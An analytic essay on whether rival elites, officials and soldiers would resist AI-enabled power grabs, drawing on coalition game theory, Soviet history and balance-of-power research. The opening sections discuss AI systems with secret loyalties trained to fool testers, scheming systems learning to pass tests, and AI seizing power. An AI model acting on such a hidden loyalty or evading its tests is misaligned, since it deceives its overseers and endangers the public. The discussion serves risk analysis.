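# Rival elites, officials and interest groups as defenders against AI-enabled power grabs

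## The argument that every power grab has self-interested opponents

A power grab is an attempt by a person or small group to take control of a state or other major institution outside the limits that bind them. In an AI-enabled power grab, artificial intelligence supplies labour, force or advantages that the attacker would otherwise need many willing people to provide. People who worry about advanced AI often discuss this danger alongside misalignment, in which AI systems pursue aims nobody intended. On one view, power grabs are harder to prevent because a clever human is working against every safeguard. The reply is that power grabs also give other people a motive to resist, since anyone who tries to take all the power threatens those who already hold some.

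Tom Davidson, who studies these risks at Forethought, a research group in Oxford, has made points that support both views. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit, he compared two ways an AI system might come to hide its purposes. A scheming system acquires a hidden aim by accident during ordinary training, while a system has a secret loyalty if somebody deliberately trains it to secretly serve a particular person or group. Davidson thinks a secret loyalty is technically more plausible because somebody is working to install it and fool the testers. In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, on AXRP, he added that a scheming system would have to work out on its own how to pass every test and when to act, whereas a company could assign a million AI researchers to teach a system how. The staff who install the loyalty might also read the code for the tests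 in advance or collude with the people who run them.

Strictly, this shows that the danger could arrive early. It also matters for prevention because an attacker in high office can lobby, mislead and dismiss the people who guard against a power grab. But Davidson has also made the optimistic case. In the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)*, he said that preventing a coup is in everyone's interest, that no small group has complete control at present, and that people who understand the risk can keep each other in check, so the problem is solvable in principle. His rough odds favour neither case. He gave about 10% for an AI-enabled coup in the United States and about the same for a takeover by AI itself, and called the number "very made up".

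### Coups by soldiers, presidents and companies

In a military coup, members of the armed forces, usually senior officers, take over the state. A general sends battalions to seize important buildings, intimidates likely opponents and announces victory on the radio. If nobody contradicts the announcement, people start to believe it. Davidson counts more than 200 successful military coups in the second half of the twentieth century, though almost none in mature democracies. A very small force can succeed if the rest of the army stands aside. In 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, Davidson's colleague Rose Hadshar cites the 60 troops who deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967 and the ten soldiers who carried out Ghana's coup of 1981.

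In an executive coup, or self-coup, a head of state who holds office lawfully fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists, changes the laws and removes one check after another. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for some forty years before Hugo Chávez won office with a mandate for reform. Over the next ten or twenty years nearly all the checks on the presidency disappeared, with no single day on which the old order ended. This gradual change helps the attacker because each step looks like ordinary, if rough, politics.

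A seizure of power by an AI company has much less precedent. The closest case Davidson gives is the "banana republic", where an American fruit company arranged a military coup in a poor country to suit its business. He knows of no arms manufacturer that has tried to overthrow a government it supplies, which he attributes to weapons needing soldiers, whom the state trains, and to states buying from several firms that would all have to collude. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and the market for the most capable AI might shrink to one, two or three companies. He most fears that a company's AI systems could carry a secret loyalty, which each generation would build into the next until it reached military equipment.

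Unlike a president, the company must conceal the system's loyalty, perhaps for years, and a new testing method applied to an old copy of the system could expose the whole scheme. If opponents discovered it, they would immediately agree that it was illegitimate. A president can openly demand that military AI obey the commander-in-chief and present this as the normal chain of command, so opponents who see what is happening may not agree that it is illegitimate.

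### Alignment and tractability

Alignment means making AI systems reliably pursue the aims and respect the limits intended for them. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, defines it as getting an AI to do what a person wants. Alignment in Filan's sense cannot rule out a power grab, since a robot army that carries out a president's unlawful orders is doing what a person wants. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that the risk exists whether or not developers learn to align AI. If they do, they can align it to one person. If they fail without realising it, an attacker may stage a coup with systems that later seize power for themselves. Only obvious misalignment makes an attempt less likely, because few people would attempt a coup with an army that might turn on them.

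Tractability is how much a problem shrinks for a given amount of added work. 80,000 Hours calls it "solvability" and weighs it alongside the scale of a problem and how few people are working on it. It is easy to confuse with how likely the problem is to occur. Suppose rival politicians would stop any attempted coup even without help. Coups would then be rare, but an extra year of work on preventing them would achieve almost nothing. Self-interested opponents make a problem more tractable only when they lack something that other people can give them, such as a warning, evidence or a legal basis for acting.

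### Madison's version

The idea that rivalry can protect liberty is much older than AI. Hadshar has compared checking companies and governments at once to framing the United States Constitution, because each time you add a check, you have to ask what will check it. In February 1788, while the states were deciding whether to ratify the Constitution, a New York newspaper printed an essay on this question under the pen name Publius. James Madison and Alexander Hamilton both claimed to have written it, and evidence in the text points to Madison.

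In *The Federalist 51*, Madison asked how to keep the branches of government separate in practice, since provisions imposed from outside had proved inadequate. He proposed arranging the offices so that their holders would restrain one another. The members of each branch should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others, and should not depend on them for their pay. He made an exception for the appointment of judges, because they need special qualifications and their permanent tenure soon frees them from whoever appointed them. Each officeholder also needs the constitutional means to resist encroachment and a personal motive for using them. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," Madison wrote, and he called this a policy of supplying "by opposite and rival interests, the defect of better motives".

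He saw limits to relying on rivalry. The branches cannot all be equally able to defend themselves, and the legislature tends to dominate in a republic, so he proposed dividing it into two houses and strengthening the executive. He doubted that an absolute veto would be enough, since a president might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. He treated rivalry as an auxiliary precaution and dependence on the people as the primary control.

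Madison was defending a design for public offices, so he could give officeholders both the means and the motive to resist encroachments on their power. A general or company director facing an AI-enabled power grab has a motive to resist even if nobody designed one. Whether they have the means depends on how much the attacker still needs from them.

### The AI version and its doubts

Hadshar's profile applies Madison's idea to AI. One of her reasons for thinking the problem can be solved is that preventing extreme concentration of power serves almost everyone, including most of today's powerful people, "who might otherwise lose out to their rivals". If ten equally placed contenders are heading for a contest that one of them will win outright, each has nine chances in ten of losing, and so has good reason to prefer rules that stop the contest. Davidson and colleagues make the same point using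 a "veil of ignorance", which means choosing rules without knowing what position one will occupy under them. Behind such a veil, even the most powerful leaders should want strong protections, and if they reach a consensus early, they can hold each other to it. Timing matters because a contender who discovers that he is well ahead is no longer behind the veil, and the people he has outpaced must then restrain him.

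The same profile gives several reasons this may not work. Attackers can obscure their actions and disrupt others' attempts to coordinate. Even without plotting, very fast technical change and subtly biased AI advisers could leave most people unable to follow events. People in authority may also remove safeguards set up by others when those safeguards become inconvenient. Hadshar adds that the people best placed to gain from concentrated power are already powerful and may fight reform. Davidson and colleagues accept that leaders may remove safeguards, but think the danger is only partial. They argue that a leader cannot unilaterally cancel every protection (such as government oversight and terms of service enforced by the technology itself), and that some leaders will consider seizing power only if a clear opportunity appears.

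Zershaaneh Qureshi, interviewing Hadshar for 80,000 Hours, asked why the public, existing elites and the staff of trailing AI companies would fail to stop a power grab if they would all lose from it. Hadshar's main answers were speed and confusion. She thinks elites already neglect their own interests, since catastrophic risks from AI threaten them too and they remain divided about what to do. They may be busy with a looming war or mass unemployment, or unable to tell ordinary collusion among business leaders from a bid that would permanently remove their power. The attacker may also buy them off, because AI could make anyone who owns capital so rich that they would accept losing their political voice. She accepted that people will fight "tooth and nail" where the threat is plain and they have nothing more urgent to deal with.

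These are conjectures about situations nobody has yet lived through, and Hadshar presents them that way. She agrees with Qureshi that most powerful people have an interest in stopping a power grab, so their disagreement is about whether those people will act on it.

### Who counts as a motivated defender

A motivated defender is a person or group that would resist a power grab because they would lose from it, whatever their principles. The most important are rival elites, people with independent power (office, money, force or followers) who compete with the attacker. Suppose a president orders an election cancelled. A general who refuses to enforce the order because she swore an oath to the constitution, and would refuse even if it ended her career, is a principled defender. The supreme court acts as an institutional check when it rules the order void, but the ruling has effect only if officials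 and soldiers act on it. The opposition leader, who expected to win, is a motivated defender when he calls on provincial governors to hold the vote anyway. He may stop if the president offers him the post of prime minister.

Self-interest is more common than principle, so a defence that rests on it does not need exceptional people. But self-interested defenders resist a power grab only while they expect to lose from it, and they have no reason to object to one of their own. Rivalry can therefore stop one attacker and still leave another in control of the state. Hadshar warns that talk of the danger could itself trigger a scramble, in which people who think everyone else is consolidating power try to seize it first. She also notes that government oversight of AI companies may make a coup by a company harder but one by officials easier.

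### The five premises

Written out in full, the argument needs five premises.

1. Most holders of power would lose from the power grab. The threat to this premise is the bribe. An attacker can offer a share of the gains, and whether rival leaders resist or join depends partly on whether they could hold on to that share afterwards. Davidson and colleagues point out that a successful coup leader could later replace even close allies with loyal AI systems, which ought to make such offers less attractive to anyone who thinks ahead.

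2. They have the means to block the attempt. Historically this has been a fairly safe assumption, because even dictators rely on other people to collect taxes and carry guns. Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that eventually gave way to a more democratic one because dissatisfaction had spread so widely through society. AI that can do the work of soldiers and officials would take this leverage away.

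3. They will notice in time and act together. Davidson follows the political scientist Naunihal Singh, whose book *Seizing Power* treats a coup as a contest over expectations: soldiers want to end up on the winning side, so they do what they think the other soldiers will do. A majority that privately opposes the coup can therefore submit to it. On Davidson's estimate, an attacker with the secret loyalty of 10% of a military's AI systems could succeed if the other 90% did nothing in a crisis.

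4. AI does not weaken the defenders more than it helps them. Filan asked the natural question, which is why other people would not use powerful AI to stop the person misusing it. They could, if they had it. The answer changes under exclusive access, where a few people can use AI far more capable than anyone else's, and it changes again if a head of state alone decides whom the army's machines obey.

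5. Alignment lacks comparable defenders. This premise is about the other problem. A misaligned AI could ruin powerful people as thoroughly as a human rival could, and companies have commercial reasons to want products that behave, so it is far from obvious that selfish motives favour only one of the two causes.

If all five hold, an attacker will meet effective resistance from people acting in their own interest, and power grabs should succeed less often than AI's capabilities alone would suggest. People working against power grabs could also expect to find influential allies that people working on alignment would not. That would make power grabs the more tractable problem only if the allies still need help. If they would win without it, the effort is better spent on alignment, where other people's self-interest does not provide the same protection.

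The argument can also keep some of its force when a premise fails, depending on which one. If most powerful people would gain from the power grab, the attacker recruits them, and only those left out of the deal oppose it. If they would lose but have no means of resisting, their motive to resist makes no difference. If they have both motive and means but fail to notice the threat or to coordinate, the case for tractability suffers less and may even be stronger, since better information could lead them to act. If AI eventually weakens defenders on balance, the argument would still hold until then, and early work on safeguards would be much more valuable than late work. If alignment also has selfish supporters, power grabs would still have opponents, and only the claim that they are easier to prevent than misalignment would have to be dropped.

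Someone who gave each of the first four premises an 80% chance, and treated them as independent, would put the chance that all four hold at about 41%. But the premises are probably not independent. A company that hides a secret loyalty keeps its opponents from noticing, and once its systems run the army, those opponents also lose the means to resist. Such links make it more likely that all four premises hold together, so 41% would be too low. They also mean that when the defence fails, it will tend to fail in several places at once, and a remedy aimed at only one of them may come too late.

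## When rival leaders resist a power grab and when they join it

The first premise, that most holders of power would lose from a power grab, is false if enough of them can accept the attacker's offer and keep what they receive.

The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin worked out when such an offer is worth taking in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). In their model, each player's power is a single number that combines guns, money, offices and followers. A group can permanently throw out everyone else if it holds more than half of the remaining players' total power. The players left at the end share the gains in proportion to their power, so each player wants above all to be in the group that ends up ruling, and after that wants the group's total power to be small. Nobody can make a binding promise, because no court can enforce one. A leader who promises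 his allies safety will therefore keep his word only if breaking it would hurt him, and every player foresees this.

### Why pairs break up and trios can last

If a general has power 5 and a party chief has power 4, the general holds more than half of their combined power and can expel the party chief whenever he likes, whatever he promised when they became allies. An alliance of two therefore ends with the stronger partner ruling alone, unless the two are equally powerful.

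Now add a minister with power 3. The total is 12, so a group needs more than 6 to remove anyone. Nobody has that much alone, but any two of them do. If the general and the party chief removed the minister, the party chief would be left alone with a stronger man, so he refuses to join. The party chief and the minister could remove the general, with 7 against 5, but the minister would be the next to go, so he refuses. He turns down the general for the same reason. All three stay in power because the stronger member of any pair would go on to remove the weaker one.

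Acemoglu and colleagues call a coalition like this self-enforcing, meaning that no subgroup is both able and willing to expel the rest. They show that when players are nearly equal, only coalitions of one, three, seven, fifteen and so on can last. A coalition of four fails because three members can expel the fourth and then be safe from each other. Three members can still have a majority in a coalition of five or six, but not in one of seven. A subgroup of four, five or six could expel the rest of the seven, but it would then keep shrinking, so its more vulnerable members will not join it.

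Seven of ten roughly equal contenders would therefore throw out the other three and stop there, rather than fight until one ruled alone. Rivalry in this model seldom protects everybody, but it can leave several contenders sharing power.

### When the strongest player loses and when he finds partners

In one of the paper's examples, a president with power 10 joins the three players who have 3, 4 and 5. The total is now 22, so he falls just short of a majority. If he won over the general and the party chief, the three of them would have 19 units and could easily defeat the minister. But the president would hold 10 of those 19, more than half, and could then expel both partners, as he could with any other pair. The three weaker players have 12 units between them, enough to beat him, and they know their coalition would hold afterwards, so they remove him.

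In another example, the minister has 2 units of power, the party chief 4, the general 7 and the president 10. The president is exactly as strong as before and his three rivals are slightly stronger in total, with 13 units, but they do not combine against him. The general now has 7 of those 13 units, so he would rule alone after a victory, and the minister and the party chief would only have replaced one ruler with another. The party chief and the general do better by joining the president and removing the minister. Together they have 11 units to the president's 10, so they could defeat him if he turned on either of them. Neither could safely betray the other, because the one who remained would be weaker than the president.

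The premise that most power holders lose from a power grab therefore holds for only some distributions of power. It depends on whether the people the attacker wants to recruit could still stop him later, and whether they could trust one another if they turned him down. Davidson and colleagues expect coup leaders with loyal AI to be able to discard their allies, which would make the deal in the second example unsafe. If the president's power is about to pass 11, his partners' combined strength no longer protects them. This should turn the general against him, but it doesn't help the party chief, who loses to the president if he joins him and to the general if he doesn't.

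### How long rivals would have to act

Acemoglu and colleagues hold everyone's power fixed, but AI might not. Suppose that in their example, with powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10, AI steadily increases the president's power from 10 while his rivals' power stays the same. Once his power passes 12, an increase of only a fifth, he has more than half of the total and can rule alone. His rivals have about 96 days to notice the danger, find each other, agree and act if his power doubles every year, or about 24 days if it doubles every three months.

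Only the difference between growth rates matters. If the rivals' power doubles every year while the president's doubles every three months, the rivals have about 32 days before the balance tips. If everyone's power grows at the same rate, it never tips. One would expect the gap to grow if the president's circle had exclusive access to the best AI.

Growth in one member's power can also break up a stable coalition. If the general in the trio of 3, 4 and 5 doubles his power every year, in about six months he will pass 7, the combined power of the other two, and be able to expel them both. The party chief wants to remove him before then and needs the minister's help. But removing the general would leave the minister alone with the party chief, who is stronger. The minister loses either way, and sooner if he helps, so he has no selfish reason to resist the power grab even though it threatens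 him.

A guarantee he could rely on would change his mind. It might come from a court whose orders soldiers obey, or from another powerful person who would side with him if the party chief broke the agreement. People outside the contest could make a difference here, since the rivals cannot supply the guarantee themselves.

These day counts illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Nobody knows how to measure a leader's power in units, let alone how quickly AI would multiply it. The model also assumes that everyone knows everyone else's strength. A company whose AI systems in the army were secretly loyal to it would look far weaker than it was, and rivals who put its power at 9 when it was really 13 would miss their chance to stop it. The model also leaves out the risk and effort of resisting, so it contains no free-rider problem, in which each opponent leaves the danger to the others.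 Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, a survey of this field, warn against mistaking such games for descriptions of a real dictatorship and regard them as tools for studying institutions, organisations and social relations.

### Allies who leave and come back

The rule that ousted players never return is the least realistic. Exiles have returned with armies, and politicians with the support of voters. Egorov and Sonin mention Hungary as a country that seemed to have mature democratic institutions and then came close to sliding back into authoritarian rule. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, had governed Hungary since 2010 when Péter Magyar broke with the party in February 2024.

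Magyar was a minor insider, a lawyer who had held posts in state-owned companies and had been married to Judit Varga, a former justice minister. In February 2024 the country's president resigned over a pardon she had granted in a child-abuse case, and Varga, who had countersigned it, withdrew from public life. Magyar gave up his posts, accused the ruling party's leaders of hiding behind the two women and began attacking the government for corruption. In the European Parliament election that June, his new party won about 30% of the vote.

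In the model, Magyar would have left with the little power he had and had no further influence, but Hungarian voters gave him more power than he ever had inside the ruling party. His case offers some hope that a leader's own side will produce opponents, though he broke with Fidesz fourteen years after it took office. A defector needs time to find followers and an election in which they can vote for him. A slow executive coup may leave him both for years, but a sudden military coup does not.

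### Stalin's colleagues

Members of the Soviet Politburo, the small committee that ran the Communist Party and through it the state, made nearly every move in the model. When Lenin died in January 1924, many saw Leon Trotsky, who had built the Red Army, as his heir. Joseph Stalin, Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev joined forces to push Trotsky aside. By the end of 1925 Stalin had broken with Zinoviev and Kamenev and was relying on Nikolai Bukharin, Alexei Rykov and Mikhail Tomsky, whom he turned on in 1928 and 1929.

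Bukharin saw the threat from Stalin and went secretly to Kamenev in July 1928 to propose an alliance, but Kamenev had already lost his place in the leadership and had little to offer. Stalin had Zinoviev and Kamenev shot in 1936, and Bukharin and Rykov in 1938. Tomsky killed himself before he could be arrested, and a Soviet agent murdered Trotsky in Mexico in 1940.

All six of Stalin's rivals had independent standing and ample reason to stop him, and together they could probably have done it in 1924. They misjudged who was most dangerous. Trotsky was more famous, but Stalin, as general secretary, controlled appointments throughout the party and gained supporters with every expulsion. Each alliance also seemed sensible to the people who joined it, because it removed the rival they feared most at the time. By the time the threat was plain, they had spent five years removing one another from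 power and could no longer stop him together.

Stalin's successors behaved differently. When he died in March 1953, Lavrenty Beria controlled the security police, and the other leaders had reason to think he would use it against them. They arrested him at a meeting in June and had him shot in December. In 1957 a majority of the Presidium, as the Politburo was then known, tried to dismiss Nikita Khrushchev. He appealed to the much larger Central Committee, the army helped fly the committee's members to Moscow, and he won. His opponents lost their positions but were not killed. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from office in 1964.

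No Soviet leader after 1953 ruled as Stalin had, in large part because the people around each leader acted in their own interest. They knew from experience how dangerous one-man rule was for men in their position. But they were protecting the leadership against one of its members, and the country remained a dictatorship.

### What insiders do after they win

Worldwide figures give the same mixed picture. Egorov and Sonin report an estimate by the political scientist Milan Svolik that coups brought down 205 of 303 authoritarian rulers, more than two-thirds. The 303 include only rulers who lost power by unconstitutional means, so the figure does not show that most dictators are removed by their own side. Of the other 98, popular uprisings removed 32, public pressure to democratise removed 30, assassins killed 20 and foreign intervention toppled 16. The count excludes rulers who died naturally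 in office, lost an election or handed over power under the regime's own rules. It therefore omits Stalin, the clearest example of a ruler whose rivals failed to stop him.

(Egorov and Sonin date the estimate to the years from 1945 to 2002, while Svolik's book, *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, covers 1946 to 2008.)

So the people who force authoritarian rulers out are usually insiders, which supports the idea that rival elites are the opponents who matter most. But the data don't show how often rivals defeat power grabs, because they include only rulers who had already taken power and leave out the many who kept it until they died.

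Insiders who remove an autocrat may not bring democracy. According to Egorov and Sonin, most new authoritarian leaders come to power by overthrowing the previous one. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) collected data on the 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010, and distinguished three possible outcomes when an autocrat loses power: elected leaders replace his group, someone from the group takes over and preserves the regime, or a different group sets up its own autocracy. About half of all regime changes were from one autocracy to another. Because a change of leader within the same group does not count as a regime change, democracy must have followed a smaller share of autocrats' departures than of regime changes.

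Rival elites can thus defeat a power grab and leave everyone else no freer. Their resistance may still help ordinary citizens. Newson and Trebbi (2018), cited by Egorov and Sonin, argue that "winner-take-all" misdescribes many dictatorships, because factions that cannot defeat one another settle into a balance. Citizens may find a ruler who has to bargain easier to live with than one who does not, and a regime that changes hands can change again. AI could remove that chance of further change. If an attacker has built an army of machines that obeys whoever holds the top office, a rival who deposes him inherits it and has just as much reason to keep it.

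### States facing a would-be empire

Political scientists have studied a similar problem among states for much longer. Balancing means joining with others against the strongest party, or building up one's own strength to match it. Bandwagoning means joining the strongest party for safety or for a share of the gains. Balance-of-power theory holds that a state rarely dominates a system of states for long, because the other leading states balance against any state that comes close to doing so. If that were a general law, it would be good evidence for the premise that rival elites will resist a power grab. States have their own armies and a great deal to lose from conquest, so their motive and means to resist are unusually clear.

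Scholars drew balance-of-power theory mainly from modern European history, where no conqueror managed to hold the whole continent. In *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) tested it elsewhere, in eight case studies spanning more than two thousand years, and found no general tendency towards balance. In the companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History*, Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) explain that they left out modern Europe because evidence from the place that inspired a theory cannot show that it holds anywhere else. Their cases include Assyria and its neighbours, the Greek cities facing Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India and China, the Americas before and after European conquest, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

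Each case study covered both the outcome and whether the weaker states had tried to prevent it. Outcomes alone would not distinguish a coalition that fought hard and lost from no coalition at all. Kaufman and colleagues write that the outcome was "over and over again" hegemony, which they define as one state's effective control over the foreign policy of others.

The explanations for why states failed to check a rising power apply easily to a contest inside a government. States were unsure who the real threat was, and if several powers wanted to dominate, weakening one helped another. States far from the danger left those nearby to deal with it. A state might side with a strong but distant power against a weaker neighbour that worried it more. A rising power could reward individual opponents for staying out, or bribe officials within an opposing state. If it governed its conquests well, it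 could use their resources to make more, just as an attacker who captures a ministry or a police force can use it against the remaining institutions.

In ancient China, seven large states competed for more than two centuries, and six of them had good reason to fear Qin, the strongest. They formed alliances against Qin several times, but its ministers broke up these alliances by making separate offers to the members. Qin conquered all six between 230 and 221 BCE. Qi, which had not helped the others, fell last. According to the historian Sima Qian, Qin's agents had bribed Qi's chief minister.

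Defenders of the theory have replied mostly by narrowing it. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, agree that it is not universal and apply it to Europe and perhaps some other self-contained continental systems. They find that over the past five centuries, states often formed coalitions against a dominant land power in Europe. States did this much less often against the leading sea power, and allied with it more often than against it. Levy and Thompson argue that this is because sea powers wanted access to markets more than they wanted other great powers' territory.

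This may be the most useful result in the debate for thinking about AI. It suggests that powerful parties respond to visible threats to what they hold, but can tolerate a very large concentration of power that does not seem aimed at them. A general who moves tanks into the capital resembles a land power, while an AI company that sells useful services to every ministry, party and business is more like a sea power. Such a company may gain allies for years even as they come to depend on it. The comparison is loose, and a company that hoped to exploit this tolerance would still have to hide its aims.

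Parent and Rosato (2015), in *Balancing in Neorealism*, defend neorealism in another way. They find that over the past two centuries great powers usually avoided alliances but consistently armed themselves and copied their rivals' military advances. On this view, each state resists by keeping up with its rivals. This avoids having to trust an ally, but it is open only to those who can obtain what the leader has. A second AI company might do so by copying a breakthrough, but a supreme court or an opposition party has no comparable way to keep up.

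Nexon (2009), in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, reviewed four books on the balance of power and concluded that balance is not the normal condition of international politics, though a weak version of the theory might survive. Walt (2026), in *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again*, says we should have expected the world's reaction to Donald Trump's threats. Walt is known for the view that states balance against threats rather than power itself, which fits the contrast between land and sea.

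The market for the most capable AI might narrow to two or three firms, so systems with three great powers are relevant here. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, a study of three such systems in the ancient and medieval world, concludes that they are more warlike than systems with two powers or with many. The two weaker powers usually ally against the strongest, which seems to contradict the coalition model, where the weaker partner should refuse for fear of what comes after. But these alliances can break as the model would lead one to expect. In one of the study's cases, third-century China, the southern rulers who founded Shu and Wu had joined forces against the northern regime that became Wei. In 219 CE, while Shu's leading general was fighting in the north, Wu's army seized the territory behind him.

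The same study finds that when one of three powers suddenly weakens, the other two race to prey on it. If a power grab fails and the attacker's position collapses, his rivals could similarly race to take over his troops, data centres or loyal officials. Whoever gets them first may be the next person the others have to stop.

### Striking first

Fear can lead subordinates to attack a ruler even when they have no ambition to rule. Egorov and Sonin observe that a dictator's subordinates organise coups because they want power, or simply because they fear that the dictator will come to see them as a threat. This fear is often reasonable, because competent subordinates are the most able to betray a ruler. Dictators therefore often surround themselves with loyal mediocrities, and a talented general risks being purged for his talent alone.

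This motive can be strong even in someone with no desire to rule. Suppose a general would be just as happy in his present position as in power, but thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival will seize power and destroy him. He has a 70% chance of surviving if he waits, so striking first is safer if his own coup has a better than 70% chance of success. If he comes to think the rival's chance is 50%, his coup needs only a better than 50% chance. The rival can make the same calculation about him, and any precaution either of them takes, such as moving a trusted regiment closer to the capital, will look to the other like preparation for an attack.

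Hadshar fears that talking about the danger could set off a scramble, and this is the mechanism that would drive it. Rival AI companies would face the same temptation if each expected the winner to gain a permanent lead.

How much a contender fears losing depends partly on what happens to losers. Egorov and Sonin note that rulers who execute predecessors or purge challengers have more to lose themselves if the regime falls. After 1957, Soviet leaders had evidence that a defeated man could live out his life on a pension. When his colleagues moved to oust him in October 1964, Khrushchev told one of them that he would not resist, and he retired to a house outside Moscow.

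## Officials and soldiers who can refuse to cooperate

Unlike rival leaders, most of the people an attacker depends on have no money, followers or troops of their own, but they can refuse to do their jobs. In March 1920 a brigade of German soldiers marched into Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist politician, as chancellor. The army's commanders would not fight the rebels, and the elected government fled. But senior civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank refused to pay him any money, and a general strike shut down the city, so he gave up after four days.

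Historians usually give the strike most of the credit for defeating Kapp, so the civil servants might not have beaten him alone. But he could not govern even though he held the capital. The argument's second premise, that opponents have the means to block a power grab, depends on attackers continuing to need people's cooperation.

### What officials can withhold

An official given an order she believes is unlawful can object to her superior, work slowly, tell a journalist or a legislator, refuse outright, or resign. Working slowly helps mainly against an attacker with a deadline, such as an election. A leak helps only if somebody outside the government can act on it. An open refusal forces her superior to back down or replace her. Resigning keeps her out of the wrongdoing but lets the attacker choose her replacement.

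How much refusal achieves depends on how many people the attacker needs. Suppose a president wants to bring a baseless case against an opposition leader, and each of ten prosecutors independently has a 20% chance of agreeing to bring it. He needs only one, and has an 89% chance of finding one, whereas the chance that all ten would agree is about one in ten million. Arresting thousands of protesters or falsifying a national vote count takes many willing people, so even a modest rate of refusal could make the plan fail, unless AI did most of the work.

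In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate burglary. Richardson resigned rather than do it, and his deputy also refused and lost his post. Nixon needed only one official to comply, and the next in line, Robert Bork, dismissed the prosecutor. The two refusals did not save the prosecutor's job, but they alerted the public that something was badly wrong. The outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor, and the president resigned the following August. Richardson's refusal worked because Congress, the courts and the press could still respond to it.

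### Self-interest and professional norms

Some officials and soldiers refuse for selfish reasons, such as the risk of losing their jobs, budgets or independence, or the fear that a later government will prosecute them. Others refuse out of respect for the law or the rules of their profession, and it is often impossible to tell which reason motivated them.

On 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers held back, and within three hours enough lawmakers had got inside to vote against the decree. Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the special forces, later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the lawmakers out and that he had not done so. Prosecutors still charged him over his part in the operation. The soldiers who held back may have respected the constitution, feared prosecution, or not understood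 what they were doing there.

An official's motive for refusing matters once an attacker starts changing the incentives. An American president can offer promotions and can also pardon federal crimes, which removes an officer's fear of federal prosecution but not his belief that an order is wrong. For most officials, most of the time, self-interest probably favours obeying, because the penalty for refusing is immediate and personal while the harm from a power grab is distant and uncertain. The exceptions are people whose own position would be in danger if the attacker won.

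### Rival armed forces

Some rulers deliberately keep separate armed forces, such as a presidential guard or a militarised police, so that one can oppose another's coup. This is called counterbalancing. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, examined new data on many countries' security forces over time and sixteen case studies, and found that coup attempts are less likely to succeed where a ruler has counterbalanced the army.

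There are two plausible reasons for this. Separate forces make a plot harder to organise, because their commanders seldom meet and would attract suspicion if they did. Having separate forces also gives some armed people a reason to fight the plotters. *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, The Strategy Bridge's review of De Bruin's 2020 book, explains how she used the sixteen attempts, twelve of which failed, to distinguish between these reasons. The incentive to resist was much more prominent in those cases than the difficulty of coordinating.

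The incentive exists because plotters cannot credibly promise to leave the presidential guard in place. A guard that stays armed after a coup is a danger to the new rulers, since the ousted president might call on it to restore him. They therefore have good reason to disband or demote it, whatever they said beforehand, and its members can foresee this. The same problem breaks up alliances in Acemoglu and colleagues' model. In Kenya, one of De Bruin's cases, air force men seized the radio station in August 1982 and announced that they had taken power. Loyal army troops and the General Service Unit, a paramilitary police force, put down the revolt, and President Daniel arap Moi ruled for another twenty years.

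De Bruin's research is some of the best evidence that self-interest can stop a power grab, because it examines why soldiers resisted as well as whether the coup failed. But counterbalancing the regular army with other armed forces did not reduce the number of coup attempts. Attempts were more likely in the year after a ruler created a new force, possibly because regular officers resented losing money and status to a rival. De Bruin acknowledges that she cannot rule out that rulers create new forces because they already expect a coup.

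The added danger could cancel the benefit for a while. Suppose a second force cut an attempt's chance of success from a half to a third but made attempts 50% more frequent. The ruler would be no safer. The kind of force seems to matter. De Bruin found that new popular militias and intelligence services were associated with a higher risk of a coup attempt, but she found no significant link for presidential guards or militarised police. Not every country fits this pattern. In Ghana, Kwame Nkrumah created a presidential guard, and the army overthrew him in 1966. De Bruin also found that a coup attempt is more likely to turn into a civil war if an armed counterweight exists. The Dominican Republic had a bloodless coup in 1963, but an attempt in 1965 became a civil war.

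Counterbalancing protects whoever is in office, so it gives the premise only limited support. If the attacker is the president, his personal guard is probably on his side, and a separate force can help him against an army that refuses to back him. Rival forces would work against an executive coup only if they depended on different people for their orders, pay and promotion, much as Madison wanted for the branches of government. De Bruin's results don't show whether armed forces arranged that way would resist a president.

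### Experiments with civil servants

Researchers have mostly studied civil servants' resistance by describing an undemocratic order to them and asking what they would do. Guedes-Neto and Peters (2025), in *Bureaucratic Resistance in Times of Democratic Backsliding*, ran survey experiments with 942 officials in the United States, the United Kingdom and Brazil. Many were willing to resist illiberal policies, with Brazilians the most willing and Americans the least.

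People may not admit in a survey that they would disobey, so Lobo, Marinho and colleagues (2025) used list experiments, which let respondents hide their answers. Everyone reports how many statements on a list apply to them, without saying which, and half the participants get a list with one extra, sensitive statement. If the short list averages 2.1 and the long list 2.5, about 40% of people accepted the sensitive statement, but nobody can tell who they are. Lobo and colleagues ran two such experiments with 557 lawyers at Brazil's federal treasury while a far-right president was in office. Many were willing to shirk when given antidemocratic instructions, and fewer were willing to sabotage those instructions. Resistance, especially sabotage, was more common among lawyers who held no political appointment and saw their role as autonomous.

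This fits both kinds of motive. A lawyer who values her independence may be protecting the law or her own freedom to decide, and in her job the two are hard to separate.

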